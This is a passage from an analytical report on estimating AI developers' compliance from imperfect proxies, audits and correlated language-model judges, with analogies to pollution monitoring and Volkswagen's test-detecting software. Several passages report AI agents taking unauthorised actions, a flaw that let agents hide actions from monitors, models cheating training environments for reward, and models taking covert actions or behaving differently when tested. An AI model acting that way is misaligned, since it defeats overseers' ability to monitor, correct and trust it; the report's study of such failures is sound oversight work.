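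Koukounari and colleagues describe two such models. A random-effects model assumes that patients vary continuously in some characteristic that affects every test's result. A finite mixture model assumes that some patients are certain to be classified correctly by every test, and that the tests make independent errors on the rest. In earlier simulations, the two models gave substantially different error rates and were typically very difficult to tell apart with ten or fewer tests. An AI regulator is unlikely to have more than ten proxies for one obligation.

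*Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) simulated two tests influenced by a shared factor, much as a release might influence two proxies. Ignoring the dependence generally caused little bias in the estimated error rates, even when the factor had a moderate effect. However, this result does not make it safe to multiply the likelihood ratios of dependent alarms.

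The direction of the bias can also change with the base rate. Walter, Macaskill and colleagues considered a test and an imperfect reference standard, each with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8, whose errors were moderately dependent. The estimate of the test's sensitivity was too low when the disease was rare and too high when it was common. Analysts who check proxies against fallible audits should expect the same problem if auditors and proxies rely on the same company documents.

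### Language models as judges

Shared errors are a particular concern when analysts use language models to monitor compliance, because models from different companies may have learned the same mistakes from similar training data. If an analyst asks several of these models whether a system card meets the law's requirements and they all say yes, their agreement may not confirm that it does.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions in one dataset and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions in another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the first dataset and 60% in the second. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have matched 13% and 33% of the time. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did more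 accurate models, even those from different companies.

Kim and colleagues also used some of the models to judge the others. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. The effect was especially strong for models from the same company or family as the judge. This is another reason to be cautious about METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which relied on a model from the same family as those that took part.

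These agreement rates do not translate directly into errors about compliance. Two judges who both give the wrong yes-or-no verdict necessarily agree, so what matters is how often they are wrong about the same cases. A measure called error consistency addresses this:

*k* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two independent judges who are each right 90% of the time would agree in 82% of cases (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually agreed in 91%, *k* would be 0.5, and they would both be wrong in 5.5% of cases instead of 1%.

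*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) extended this measure to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the probabilities that models assign to each answer. Nine models then judged written answers from 39 models without access to the correct solutions. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. The higher scores were partly deserved, since the more accurate models also tended to resemble the judges. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

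In one case, a large Qwen model scored a small Qwen model at 71% and a large Llama model at 67%, but on the multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. In a separate comparison of 130 models, mistakes became more similar as capability increased. If that trend has continued, replacing old judges with better ones would result in fewer errors, but the judges would share a larger proportion of them.

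*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a legal question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. If the models' errors were independent, 15 models that were each right only 70% of the time would produce a correct majority about 95% of the time. The errors must therefore have been strongly dependent, unless many of the models were much weaker than the best one. The study tested legal knowledge, not models' judgments of a developer's conduct.

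Shared errors weaken the case for using disagreement as the main warning sign. If judges share a misconception, they will give similar scores, and a system such as Dussert's GovLLM will never refer the case to a person. Regulators could look for such failures by having a person review some unanimous verdicts and counting how often all the judges were wrong.

### Remedies and what they cost

Grouping evidence by origin takes less work than the other remedies. The analyst traces each alarm to its source and counts all alarms from the same source as one. This still requires investigation, and it discards information when a second article contains new facts. The group also needs its own error rates. If an analyst mistakenly groups three independent proxies and records an alarm whenever any of them raises one, the false-alarm rate rises from 10% to 27%, and the likelihood ratio for an alarm falls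 to 2.9.

When the analyst can observe a common cause, such as a release, the model should include it directly. When the cause is unobserved, a random effect can stand in for it. For each proxy,

P(alarm | state *j*, *u*) = Φ(β*ⱼ* + σ*ⱼu*),

where *u* is an unknown quantity shared by all the proxies that month, such as public attention, and follows a standard normal distribution. The number β*ⱼ* sets the proxy's general alarm rate in state *j*, and σ*ⱼ* sets the strength of the shared influence. With σ equal to 1 in both states and the usual average error rates, two alarms have a ratio of about 7.4 instead of 16. Atarmla's "compliance culture" factor can't do this job, because it links compliance with different rules and leaves the errors in the evidence independent.

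A single random effect makes all the proxies move together. It cannot describe four tests that form two pairs, with dependence only within each pair (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026, *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*). Adding more random effects solves this but makes the model slower and harder to fit.

Explicit dependence terms, such as the covariances in Vacek's formula, let the analyst model each pair of proxies separately. The number of terms grows quickly, since ten proxies have 45 pairs, or 90 terms across two compliance states. Even one pair can require information beyond the test results. Dendukuri and Joseph estimated how many of 162 Cambodian refugees in Canada had a parasitic infection, using a stool examination that was positive for 25% of them and a blood test that was positive for 77%. The results of two tests are not enough to determine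 the error rates and covariances, so the researchers relied on experts' prior estimates.

| Assumption about the two tests | Estimated prevalence | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 76% | 52% to 91% |
| Covariance terms | 85% | 54% to 99% |
| Random effect | 82% | 52% to 98% |

With the covariances set to their maximum, the estimates rose to 91% with covariance terms and 95% with a random effect. Dendukuri and Joseph suggest using such calculations to find out how much assuming independence could matter. For the three alarms in month 12, the equivalent is to report a range from 49.8% to 94.1% until someone has traced their origins.

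Okkaoglu and colleagues tested another kind of explicit term, which acts on the logarithm of the probabilities and so avoids impossible values. They simulated data based on real studies of HIV, tuberculosis and other diseases. Models that included the correct pairs performed much better than models that assumed independence, though their performance varied. Models that included every pair, with priors that pull unnecessary terms towards zero, gave reasonable results if dependence existed only among patients with the disease. With more complex dependence, the fitting procedure often failed to converge. An analyst should therefore use knowledge of how the proxies work to decide which are likely to be dependent before looking at the data, as *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* recommends.

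Adding latent states is the natural way to handle differences in severity. If the model separates minor violations from serious ones, the proxies may be independent within each state. But the data do not show what the new state represents. The model might assign months with heavy press coverage to it, and an analyst might then mistake publicity for a serious violation. A few audits that record severity would help prevent this.

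An analyst can cap the combined likelihood ratio without modeling how the signs depend on each other. With a limit of 10 on each month's indirect evidence, the three alarms would raise the probability of a violation to 71.2%, which would be too high if they came from one story and too low if they were independent. The analyst also needs a lower limit, so that many silent proxies don't reduce the probability too far, and some way to handle stories that last for several months. A cap limits the error from an unknown dependence, but the choice of 10 is arbitrary.

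### Which signs are plausibly independent?

No study has measured the dependence between these signs for AI developers, so the following judgements rest on how each one works:

| Pair of signs | Possible shared error | Treat as independent? |
|---|---|---|
| System card and transparency score | Both depend on what the developer publishes | No |
| Watchdog complaint and news report | The report may repeat the complaint | No, unless the reporter has other sources |
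| Verdicts of two language models | Similar training and shared misconceptions | No, unless tests show otherwise |
| Satellite images and power records | Both may miss small sites or mistake a cryptocurrency mine for a data centre | No |
| Satellite images and chip ownership records | A developer that hides a site may also hide its purchases | Partly |
| Developer's incident report and victim's account | Both miss incidents that nobody notices | Partly |
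| Staff disclosure and outside test of safeguards | Publicity may prompt both | Yes, if neither followed the other |
| API identity test and satellite images | None obvious | Yes, but they concern different obligations |

The last pair illustrates a general difficulty. Signs with very different methods often concern different duties, so they can't confirm each other.

For the duty to follow a safety framework, a staff disclosure and an outside test of the model's safeguards are a more useful combination, because an employee's grudge or an error in the test can affect only one of them. However, a published test result might encourage an employee to come forward, or a leak might lead researchers to test the model. The analyst should therefore record when each person first raised a concern, and give more weight to a disclosure made before the first news story than to one made after it.

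## Do compliance and its measurement stay stable over time?

The basic model assumes that transition probabilities, error rates and the obligation stay constant. In 2026, AI developers rewrote their policies, paused training and extended their monitoring, sometimes within the same few weeks.

### Four changes that look alike

Stationarity can fail because the developer's conduct, the rule, a proxy's error rates, or the scope of an audit changes.

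Suppose the monthly chance of entering violation doubles to 0.06 soon after the clean audit, perhaps because the company has started to release models faster. The long-run probability of violation rises from 23.1% to 0.06/0.16, or 37.5%, and the estimate now moves 16% of the way towards it each month. A year after the audit, the probability of violation is

0.375 − (0.375 − 0.059) × 0.84¹² = 33.6%,

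not 19.9%. The chance of a violation at some point from the audit through month 12 rises from 34.7% to 55.2%. Even if the doubling starts only in month 9, the probability in month 12 is 27.5%.

The other three changes affect different parts of the calculation. In this table, the proxy again raises an alarm in month 12:

| What changes | Illustration | After the audit | Month 12, before the alarm | Month 12, after the alarm |
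|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Basic model | 5.9% | 19.9% | 49.8% |
| Conduct | Chance of entering violation doubles | 5.9% | 33.6% | 66.9% |
| Rule | A stricter rule in month 12 puts a fifth of compliant developers in violation | 5.9% | 35.9% | 59.8% |
| Proxy | False-alarm rate doubles to 0.2 | 5.9% | 19.9% | 33.1% |
| Audit coverage | The audit examined less, so its sensitivity was 0.4 | 15.9% | 21.7% | 52.6% |

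The row for the rule assumes that the proxy still responds only to breaches of the old rule. Narrow audit coverage matters most right after the audit, before the clean result loses its influence.

### When the rule changes

Until February 2026, Anthropic's voluntary safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment on 24 February but did not lower any existing safeguard, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic (2026) argued in its announcement that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model when it has a clear lead, or when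 all its competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match.

The rewrite also removed a threshold that Anthropic's models were approaching. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, AI R&D-4, but that ruling it out was becoming harder. Reaching it would have required the company to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks from misaligned models. Version 3.0 dropped this requirement too. If Anthropic had misjudged the model and had no adequate case ready, it would have been in violation on 23 February and in compliance two days later, only because of the rewrite.

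In this case, the definition of the compliance state changes. The predict step would carry the old probability past 24 February, even though the obligation it refers to no longer exists. An analyst has to start a new series for the new obligation and can keep the old series only for duties that appear in both versions.

People also disagree about whether the change was itself a violation. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. But Williams and Freund point to a footnote in the old policy that let Anthropic relax its safeguards if competitors had no equivalent ones. An analyst checking whether Anthropic follows the version in force would record no violation on 24 February, while one checking whether it keeps its promises might record a serious one. SB 53 doesn't settle the matter, because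 Anthropic uses a separate document to meet its legal obligations.

A rule change can also mean that conduct once recorded as a breach no longer counts as one. When Anthropic reviewed its own compliance in October 2024, it found that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month limit. The new policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic made the change because the shorter interval encouraged rushed tests, and it judged that the delay had posed minimal risk. But in a model fitted to the record, the resulting fall in late evaluations would look like better conduct.

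Smaller revisions can alter the evidence. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and three of the four versions after the rewrite revised a capability threshold. The July version also narrowed who must receive a completely unredacted risk report, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Other cleared staff get a version with minimal redactions. Fewer people can now compare the full report with what they know, so staff disclosures may now be a less sensitive proxy for compliance.

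A developer may also change its legally binding framework under SB 53. It must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains. For up to 30 days, an outsider could therefore compare the developer's conduct with an outdated version and wrongly report a violation.

New laws add further breaks. The dates in this table come from a legal summary by METR:

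| Date | What begins | Part of the model affected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | EU duties for developers of the largest models | The state, which was "does not apply" until then |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 in California | The state, for the same reason |
| 2 August 2026 | EU enforcement of the existing duties | Transition probabilities, if the risk of a fine changes conduct |
| 1 January 2027 | New York's law and parts of Illinois's, with 72-hour incident reporting | The boundary between compliance and violation |
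| 1 January 2028 | Framework and audit duties in Illinois | The state, and the audit evidence |

The shorter reporting deadline could greatly reduce measured compliance. Suppose the time a company takes to report an incident after discovering it is exponentially distributed with a mean of five days. The company would miss California's 15-day deadline for 5% of incidents and a 72-hour deadline for 55% of them. An analyst using a stationary model would mistake the difference for a collapse in the company's conduct.

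### Pauses and wider monitoring

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for completing tasks) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). A second pause, in September, lasted 11 days, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

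Under a duty to keep models contained during training, a pause reduces the chance of a new violation because less training takes place, but a short pause has little lasting effect. If the chance of entering violation in the running example fell to zero in month 6 and then returned to 3%, the estimate for month 12 would drop only from 19.9% to 18.7%. If the company used the pause to make its systems safer, halving the chance of entering violation from month 6 onwards, the estimate would be 13.7%. What changed during the pause therefore matters more to the estimate than how long it lasted.

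Both companies also expanded their monitoring for incidents. OpenAI's earlier monitoring did not cover all training runs in which models used tools. By August the company required it for all such runs of its more capable models, and by November it was monitoring every internal deployment with tools, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Anthropic extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its AI agents. A compliance estimate that used the old error rates would count some of the newly detected incidents as evidence of worse conduct, just as the companies were tightening their controls.

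Monitoring can also work less well than the developer believes. In October, METR and the research group Redwood reported a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The low number of alarms before the repair is therefore weaker evidence of good conduct than it once appeared.

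The companies also changed their direct checks. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as the summer's incidents revealed, and it has since added tests aimed at that behaviour. If the old tests caught the problem 20% of the time and the new ones catch it 60% of the time, both with a specificity of 0.95, a clean result would have a likelihood ratio of 0.84 under the old tests and 0.42 under the new ones. Treating the two results as equal evidence would hide most of the improvement.

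Sometimes it is unclear whether anything changed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, and OpenAI's reply that the team remains. An analyst can assign a probability to such a change instead of deciding which account is right. If there were an even chance that a reorganisation soon after the audit had doubled the risk of entering violation, the estimate for month 12 would be 26.7%, the average of 19.9% (risk unchanged) and 33.6% (risk doubled).

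### Releases between annual audits

A January 2026 audit of OpenAI would have preceded at least four releases, each with its own duty to publish a transparency report. If each release independently carried a 6% chance of a breach, the chance of at least one breach would be 21.9% over four releases and 39.0% over eight. Assuming instead a 3% chance each month of entering violation, a developer that starts the year in compliance has a 30.6% chance of breaching the duty during the year, however many models it releases.

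Some obligations begin partway through a model's development. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra might have Critical cyber capability and began to require monitoring whenever Astra used tools, in addition to monitoring during training and tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and said that the model needed stronger safeguards. An audit on 6 August would have checked fewer requirements than one on 8 August. In such cases, the compliance state should be defined for each model and its current risk rating, not just for each company and month.

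### Violations with a history

The Markov property can fail even when every rate is constant, because some violations are harder to end than others.

Suppose that 80% of violations last an average of four months and the other 20% an average of 34 months. The overall average is still ten months, as in the running example, but most old violations are from the longer-lasting group. A new violation has a 21% chance of ending within a month, while one that has already lasted a year has a 6% chance of ending in the next month. The new violation has a 17% chance of lasting a year, and the old one has a 60% chance of lasting another year. The basic model gives 28% for both. An audit report should therefore estimate when each violation began.

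A defect can persist even after a monitor detects it. Some of Anthropic's training environments let a model earn rewards by cheating. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer. Once a reviewer has cleared an environment, colleagues may have less reason to check it again.

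An audit that finds a violation can make later violation less likely if it leads the developer to make repairs. Three months after an adverse audit, the basic model still gives a 62.4% probability of violation. If the developer has a 40% chance of fixing the violation in each of those months, the probability falls to 21.0%. The chance that a violation ends then depends on whether an auditor has found it, so the model needs separate states for known and unknown violations.

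An analyst should treat a developer's statement that it has fixed a violation as a proxy, and keep the developer in the "known violation" state until someone checks the fix. For example, OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs.

### More incidents or more reports?

A rise in reported incidents can mean that more incidents occurred or that monitors detected a larger share of them, and the reports alone can't distinguish the two. Suppose a developer reports two incidents in one quarter and six in the next. If its monitors detected 20% of incidents in both quarters, the true number rose from 10 to 30. But if better monitors raised the detection rate to 60% in the second quarter, the true number stayed at 10.

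The same problem affects the alarms in the running example. Doubling the chance of entering violation raises the long-run share of months with an alarm from 17% to 21%. A rise in the false-alarm rate from 0.10 to 0.156 has the same effect with no change in conduct. Only a very large rise in alarms would show whether conduct or the proxy had changed. With a sensitivity of 0.4, the proxy raises alarms in 40% of months even when the developer is always in violation, so a long-run rate of 50% would mean that the proxy itself had changed.

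OpenAI has been reviewing its models' activity since July and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents, according to The Straits Times. A chart of these notices by date would show a surge, partly because of the review. Anthropic froze changes to its training environments in April and found problems in more than 10% of them. The company says it had been producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, so the number of defects may have risen. It also rebuilt its review process during the freeze, so the chance of finding defects may have risen too.

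An auditor can separate the two explanations by running the old and new monitors on the same stored records. If the new monitor finds 30 incidents and the old one finds only 10 of those, the old monitor was a third as sensitive. The two reports from the earlier quarter then correspond to six by the new standard, and conduct has not changed. The auditor does not need to know how many incidents both monitors missed, as long as each monitor is as sensitive on the stored records as it was in use. The estimate is rough with so few cases, since 10 out of 30 is compatible with a true share from 19% to 51%.

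The auditor also needs to know how much activity took place and how much of it the developer monitored. Six incidents in 2,000 training runs is a lower rate than two in 500. A later monitor cannot recover incidents from periods when nobody kept logs.

Changes in a written standard can cause similar confusion. In October 2026, OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledged its current models did not yet fully reflect the new text. A score for how well the models follow the Spec could therefore fall even though the models had not changed. Scoring the same models against both versions would show how much of the fall came from the change in the text.

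### Models that allow for change

When the analyst knows what might change the risk, such as a release, the transition probability can depend on it:

ln[*a*ₜ/(1 − *a*ₜ)] = β₀ + β₁*r*ₜ,

where *a*ₜ is the chance of entering violation in month *t*, and *r*ₜ is 1 in a month with a release and 0 otherwise. If the chance is 0.03 in ordinary months and 0.06 in release months, β₀ is −3.48 and β₁ is 0.72. Estimating β₁ takes a great deal of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a doubling at the usual 5% significance level, an analyst would need about 750 compliant months of each kind, even if every violation were visible. Six developers with four release months a year each would take 31 years to supply the release months. In practice the analyst would have to take β₁ from expert judgement or from another industry.

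A regime-switching model is useful when the cause is hidden but recurs. It adds a second hidden variable, for example whether the developer is under unusual competitive pressure. Suppose the monthly chance of entering violation is 0.02 in ordinary times and 0.10 under pressure. Four months after the clean audit, the probability of violation is 10% if the developer was never under pressure and 32% if it was under pressure throughout. The constant model gives 13%. With one proxy, the number of unknowns rises from four to eight, and the data must include several periods with pressure and several without. If pressure affects the whole industry at once, adding companies does not add periods.

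Change-point detection is suited to finding a lasting change in behaviour that began on an unknown date. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues explain that a change-point model assumes behaviour stays constant between abrupt breaks. An analyst can combine it with a hidden Markov model by fitting one set of transition probabilities before a possible break and another after it, then comparing this model's likelihood with that of a model that uses a single set throughout.

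Small breaks take a long time to detect. When the alarm rate rises from 17% to 21%, each month of data from one developer adds about 0.006 to the log-likelihood ratio in favour of a change. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 480 developer-months, or more than six years with six developers, even if the months were independent and the analyst knew both rates. If the rate jumped to 50%, ten months of data from one developer would be enough.

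Searching many dates also produces false discoveries. If an analyst ran 24 independent tests, one for each month, and each had a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false break would be 71%. Testing only dates chosen in advance, such as the date a law takes effect, reduces this risk but doesn't identify the cause of a break. EU enforcement, OpenAI's announcement of its pause and Anthropic's account of its new controls all fell in August 2026, so monthly data could not separate their effects.

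An analyst can discount old evidence without knowing what changed. When estimating the transition probabilities, the analyst gives each month's data 95% of the weight of the month after it, so the weight halves in about 13.5 months. The total weight never exceeds that of 20 recent months. The estimate therefore adapts quickly, but it is very noisy, because at a 3% monthly risk, 20 compliant months contain only 0.6 entries into violation on average. Discounting should apply only when estimating the transition probabilities. The predict step already reduces an old audit's influence on the estimate of the current state, so discounting the audit result as well would count its age twice.

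For duties that arise with each release, the model can advance one step per release instead of one per month. This also makes it possible to measure whether breaches persist. The Midas Project complained that three successive OpenAI releases lacked risk tiers. If each release independently had a 10% chance of lacking them, three in a row would have a probability of 0.1%. If the first release had the same 10% chance, but each release without tiers had a 90% chance of being followed by another, the probability would be 8.1%. Estimating persistence requires a long series of releases under the same duty, and a new framework would restart the series. Other duties follow the calendar, such as SB 53's annual framework review and quarterly summaries of internal risk, so a developer's record needs the date of every event as well as the AI model it concerns.

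## What if developers anticipate audits or withhold evidence?

A developer that knows the date of its next audit can prepare for it, and one that discovers its own breach can withhold the report. Regulators also tend to audit the companies they suspect. In each case, the evidence depends on the compliance state in a way the basic model omits, so the model's estimates can be badly wrong even if its formulas are correct.

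### Why a report is missing

Data are missing at random when the chance of a gap depends only on information the analyst has. Suppose a regulator requests internal test logs only in months when a developer releases a model. The other months' logs are missing, but the release dates are public, so the analyst can account for the gaps.

Data are missing not at random when the chance of a gap also depends on the missing content or the hidden state. A developer that withholds its logs only when they show a breach creates such gaps.

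In the running example, suppose the monthly proxy is an internal review that the developer may share with the regulator. As before, it raises an alarm in 40% of months in violation and 10% of compliant months. One review in five goes missing for ordinary reasons, such as staff shortages, and the developer withholds three quarters of the other reviews that contain an alarm. The probability that a month's review is missing is then

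0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.75 = 44% in violation,

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 26% in compliance.

A missing review therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.7. If the review for month 12 is missing, the probability of violation should rise from 19.9% to 29.6%, but the basic model leaves it unchanged.

Withholding also distorts the estimated base rate. With 23.1% of developers in violation, 16.9% of all reviews would contain an alarm, but only 4.8% of the shared ones would. Because 4.8% is below the proxy's false-alarm rate of 10%, Rogan and Gladen's correction would give a base rate of −17%. An analyst could suspect withholding from this impossible result, but only if they trusted the false-alarm rate.

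### Audits that follow suspicion

Hanna and Oliva (2010) explain in *The Impact of Inspections on Plant-Level Air Emissions* that American air pollution inspectors choose many of their targets by computer, using an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ranking based on plants' emissions, past compliance and local air quality. They studied about 17,200 factories between 1987 and 2001 and found that those inspected more often had higher emissions. Because emissions influence which plants are inspected, this correlation doesn't show that inspections make factories dirtier.

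Hanna and Oliva then compared each factory's emissions before and after an inspection. Emissions were 15% lower, on average, in the four years afterwards. The factories reported these figures themselves, so some of the fall could be a change in reporting. If the fall was real, it supports using different transition probabilities after an inspection.

Targeting audits biases the estimate only if the model leaves out the regulator's reasons for auditing, such as a confidential tip. Suppose a regulator audits only after a tip, and tips arrive in 30% of months in violation and 5% of compliant months. The fact that an audit took place then has a likelihood ratio of 6 in favor of violation. In month 12, it would raise the probability of violation from 19.9% to 59.8%, and a clean result would lower it to 23.9%. An analyst who knew about the clean audit but not the tip would estimate 5.0%.

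### Preparing for an audit

A developer in violation can prepare for an audit by fixing the problem permanently, as the auditor wants. It can also pause the violation until the auditor leaves, or continue it and hide the evidence. In either of these last two cases, a clean result is little evidence that the developer will comply in the following months.

Suppose preparation lowers the audit's sensitivity from 0.8 to 0.2, while compliant developers still pass 95% of the time. A clean result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.95, or 0.84, instead of 0.21. It reduces the probability of violation only from 23.1% to 20.2%, not to 5.9%. If the analyst thinks that half of violators prepare, the average sensitivity is 0.5:

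| Share of violators that prepare | Sensitivity | After a clean audit | A year later, without new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 5.9% | 19.9% |
| Half | 0.5 | 13.6% | 21.3% |
| All | 0.2 | 20.2% | 22.5% |

When violators prepare for audits, adverse findings also become weaker evidence of a violation, because auditors catch fewer violations but make just as many false findings. An adverse finding raises the probability of violation to 54.5% if all violators prepare, compared with 82.8% if none do.

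Air quality monitoring provides a natural experiment on temporary compliance. To save money, the EPA lets many monitoring sites measure particle pollution only one day in six, and publishes the dates a year ahead. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite images to measure pollution on the other five days as well, covering 1,193 sites from 2001 to 2013.

Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. Nothing else is likely to follow a six-day cycle, so the monitoring schedule is the most plausible cause. Zou also checked places where nobody had a reason to create a gap, and found none around sites that measured pollution every day or around monitors for pollutants without a legal limit. At 490 sites, a gap of about 2.1% disappeared after monitoring stopped.

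The gap was much larger than average when a county was at risk of breaking the rules. It exceeded 7% after a month in which fine-particle pollution had been above the annual standard, and disappeared when pollution was far below it. If ground-level readings differed by the same 7%, a monitor that ran only on scheduled days would understate average pollution by about 5.5%. A county with a true average of 15.5 micrograms per cubic metre would then record about 14.6 and appear to meet the standard of 15.

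Local governments seem to have contributed to the gap. They were about 10% more likely on monitored days to issue public warnings, which ask residents to drive less and save energy. The increase accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data, so it cannot explain the whole gap. Polluters can exploit a monitoring schedule only if they are able to cut back for a day, and Zou also found that large gaps were more likely in counties with many wood product manufacturers, which often run below full capacity.

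Some of an AI developer's obligations are easy to meet just for the day of an audit. For example, a company could tighten access to its model weights during an auditor's visit and relax it afterwards. It could not go back and run a safety test it had skipped before a release, although it could write a report that made a hurried test look thorough.

### Switching off the monitor

In September 2013, officials closed two lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge as political revenge, causing days of traffic jams. Around the same time, a nearby air pollution monitor in Jersey City stopped recording for 13 days, its longest gap in a decade, which the EPA attributed to an equipment malfunction.

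*What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) examines whether the monitor tended to stop when officials expected bad air. Local agencies both run the monitors and forecast pollution, so the paper uses the agencies' pollution alerts as a record of when they expected bad air. The monitor normally produced 88% of its scheduled readings, but only about 60% on the days of 21 alerts between 2007 and 2014.

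The researchers then repeated the test for 1,359 monitors. For each one, they compared the loss of readings around real alerts with the loss around randomly chosen dates. At the usual 5% level, about 68 monitors would look suspicious by chance, so they applied a correction for multiple tests. They found 14 metropolitan areas with clusters of suspicious monitors. Location played no part in the selection, so the clustering suggests a local cause.

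The federal rules make this behaviour possible. A monitor can typically miss 25% of its scheduled readings in a quarter, and the EPA ignores the missing days when it calculates averages. In a 90-day quarter with 22 highly polluted days, an agency could leave out all 22 and still meet the requirement. Mu and colleagues used other data to estimate that fine-particle pollution at the suspicious monitors exceeded 15 micrograms on 23% of the missing days. At other monitors, pollution on missing days looked the same as on recorded days.

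EPA officials suggested to the researchers that agencies might simply be taking monitors offline for maintenance to prepare them for a pollution episode. That is possible, and the data cannot show why the monitors were offline. But the missing readings would make the air look cleaner whatever the reason, so an analyst has to correct for them.

An AI developer that turns off logging for an experiment could create the same problem. Engineers might do it to save storage, or because the experiment is sensitive. If the experiments without logs are the riskiest, a low incident rate among the logged experiments will be misleading.

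### Auditors who depend on the company

In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories must choose and pay a private auditor to measure their emissions every year. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested an alternative in a two-year experiment with 473 factories.

About half the factories kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the factory. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the engineers' more closely.

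Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but in back-checks 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

The factories knew the audit dates in advance, so some could have run their filters specially for the visit. That would not easily explain why so many readings were just under the limit, because emissions vary too much for a factory to aim that precisely. Factories also paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper one would cost around 40,000 for a typical textile plant, so many auditors had probably not taken all the samples.

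The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. If the back-checks are accurate and auditors never invent a violation, audit sensitivity rose from about 35% to 86%, and the likelihood ratio of a clean reading fell from 0.65 to 0.14. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and the improvement remained when Duflo and colleagues compared the same auditor's reports under each system. An audit firm's sensitivity therefore depends on who hires and pays it as well as on its skill.

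The factories also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest ones reduced it most. The experiment introduced all the changes together, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, back-checks or bonuses.

### Products that recognise a test

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software that detected laboratory emissions tests. The software used steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that the software turned the emissions controls fully on only during a test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

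The laboratory test had a sensitivity close to zero for this violation. A pass had a likelihood ratio of about 1, and so did a hundred passes together, because every test gave the software the same cues. The discovery began with a different kind of measurement, when researchers at West Virginia University and the International Council on Clean Transportation raised questions in 2014 about the cars' emissions in use, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*.

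Cold weather or hard acceleration can also make a car emit more on the road than in the laboratory, so a gap between the two does not by itself prove cheating. In Volkswagen's case, the proof of intent came from people involved. According to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen Engineer Pleads Guilty*, an engineer admitted that he and his colleagues had designed the software to cheat after realising that they could not build an engine that met the American standard. The company later agreed to plead guilty and pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion.

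AI models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, even if nobody programmed them to. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, studied this with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They measured how often models took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information. After training designed to prevent such actions, the rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4% across 26 evaluations.

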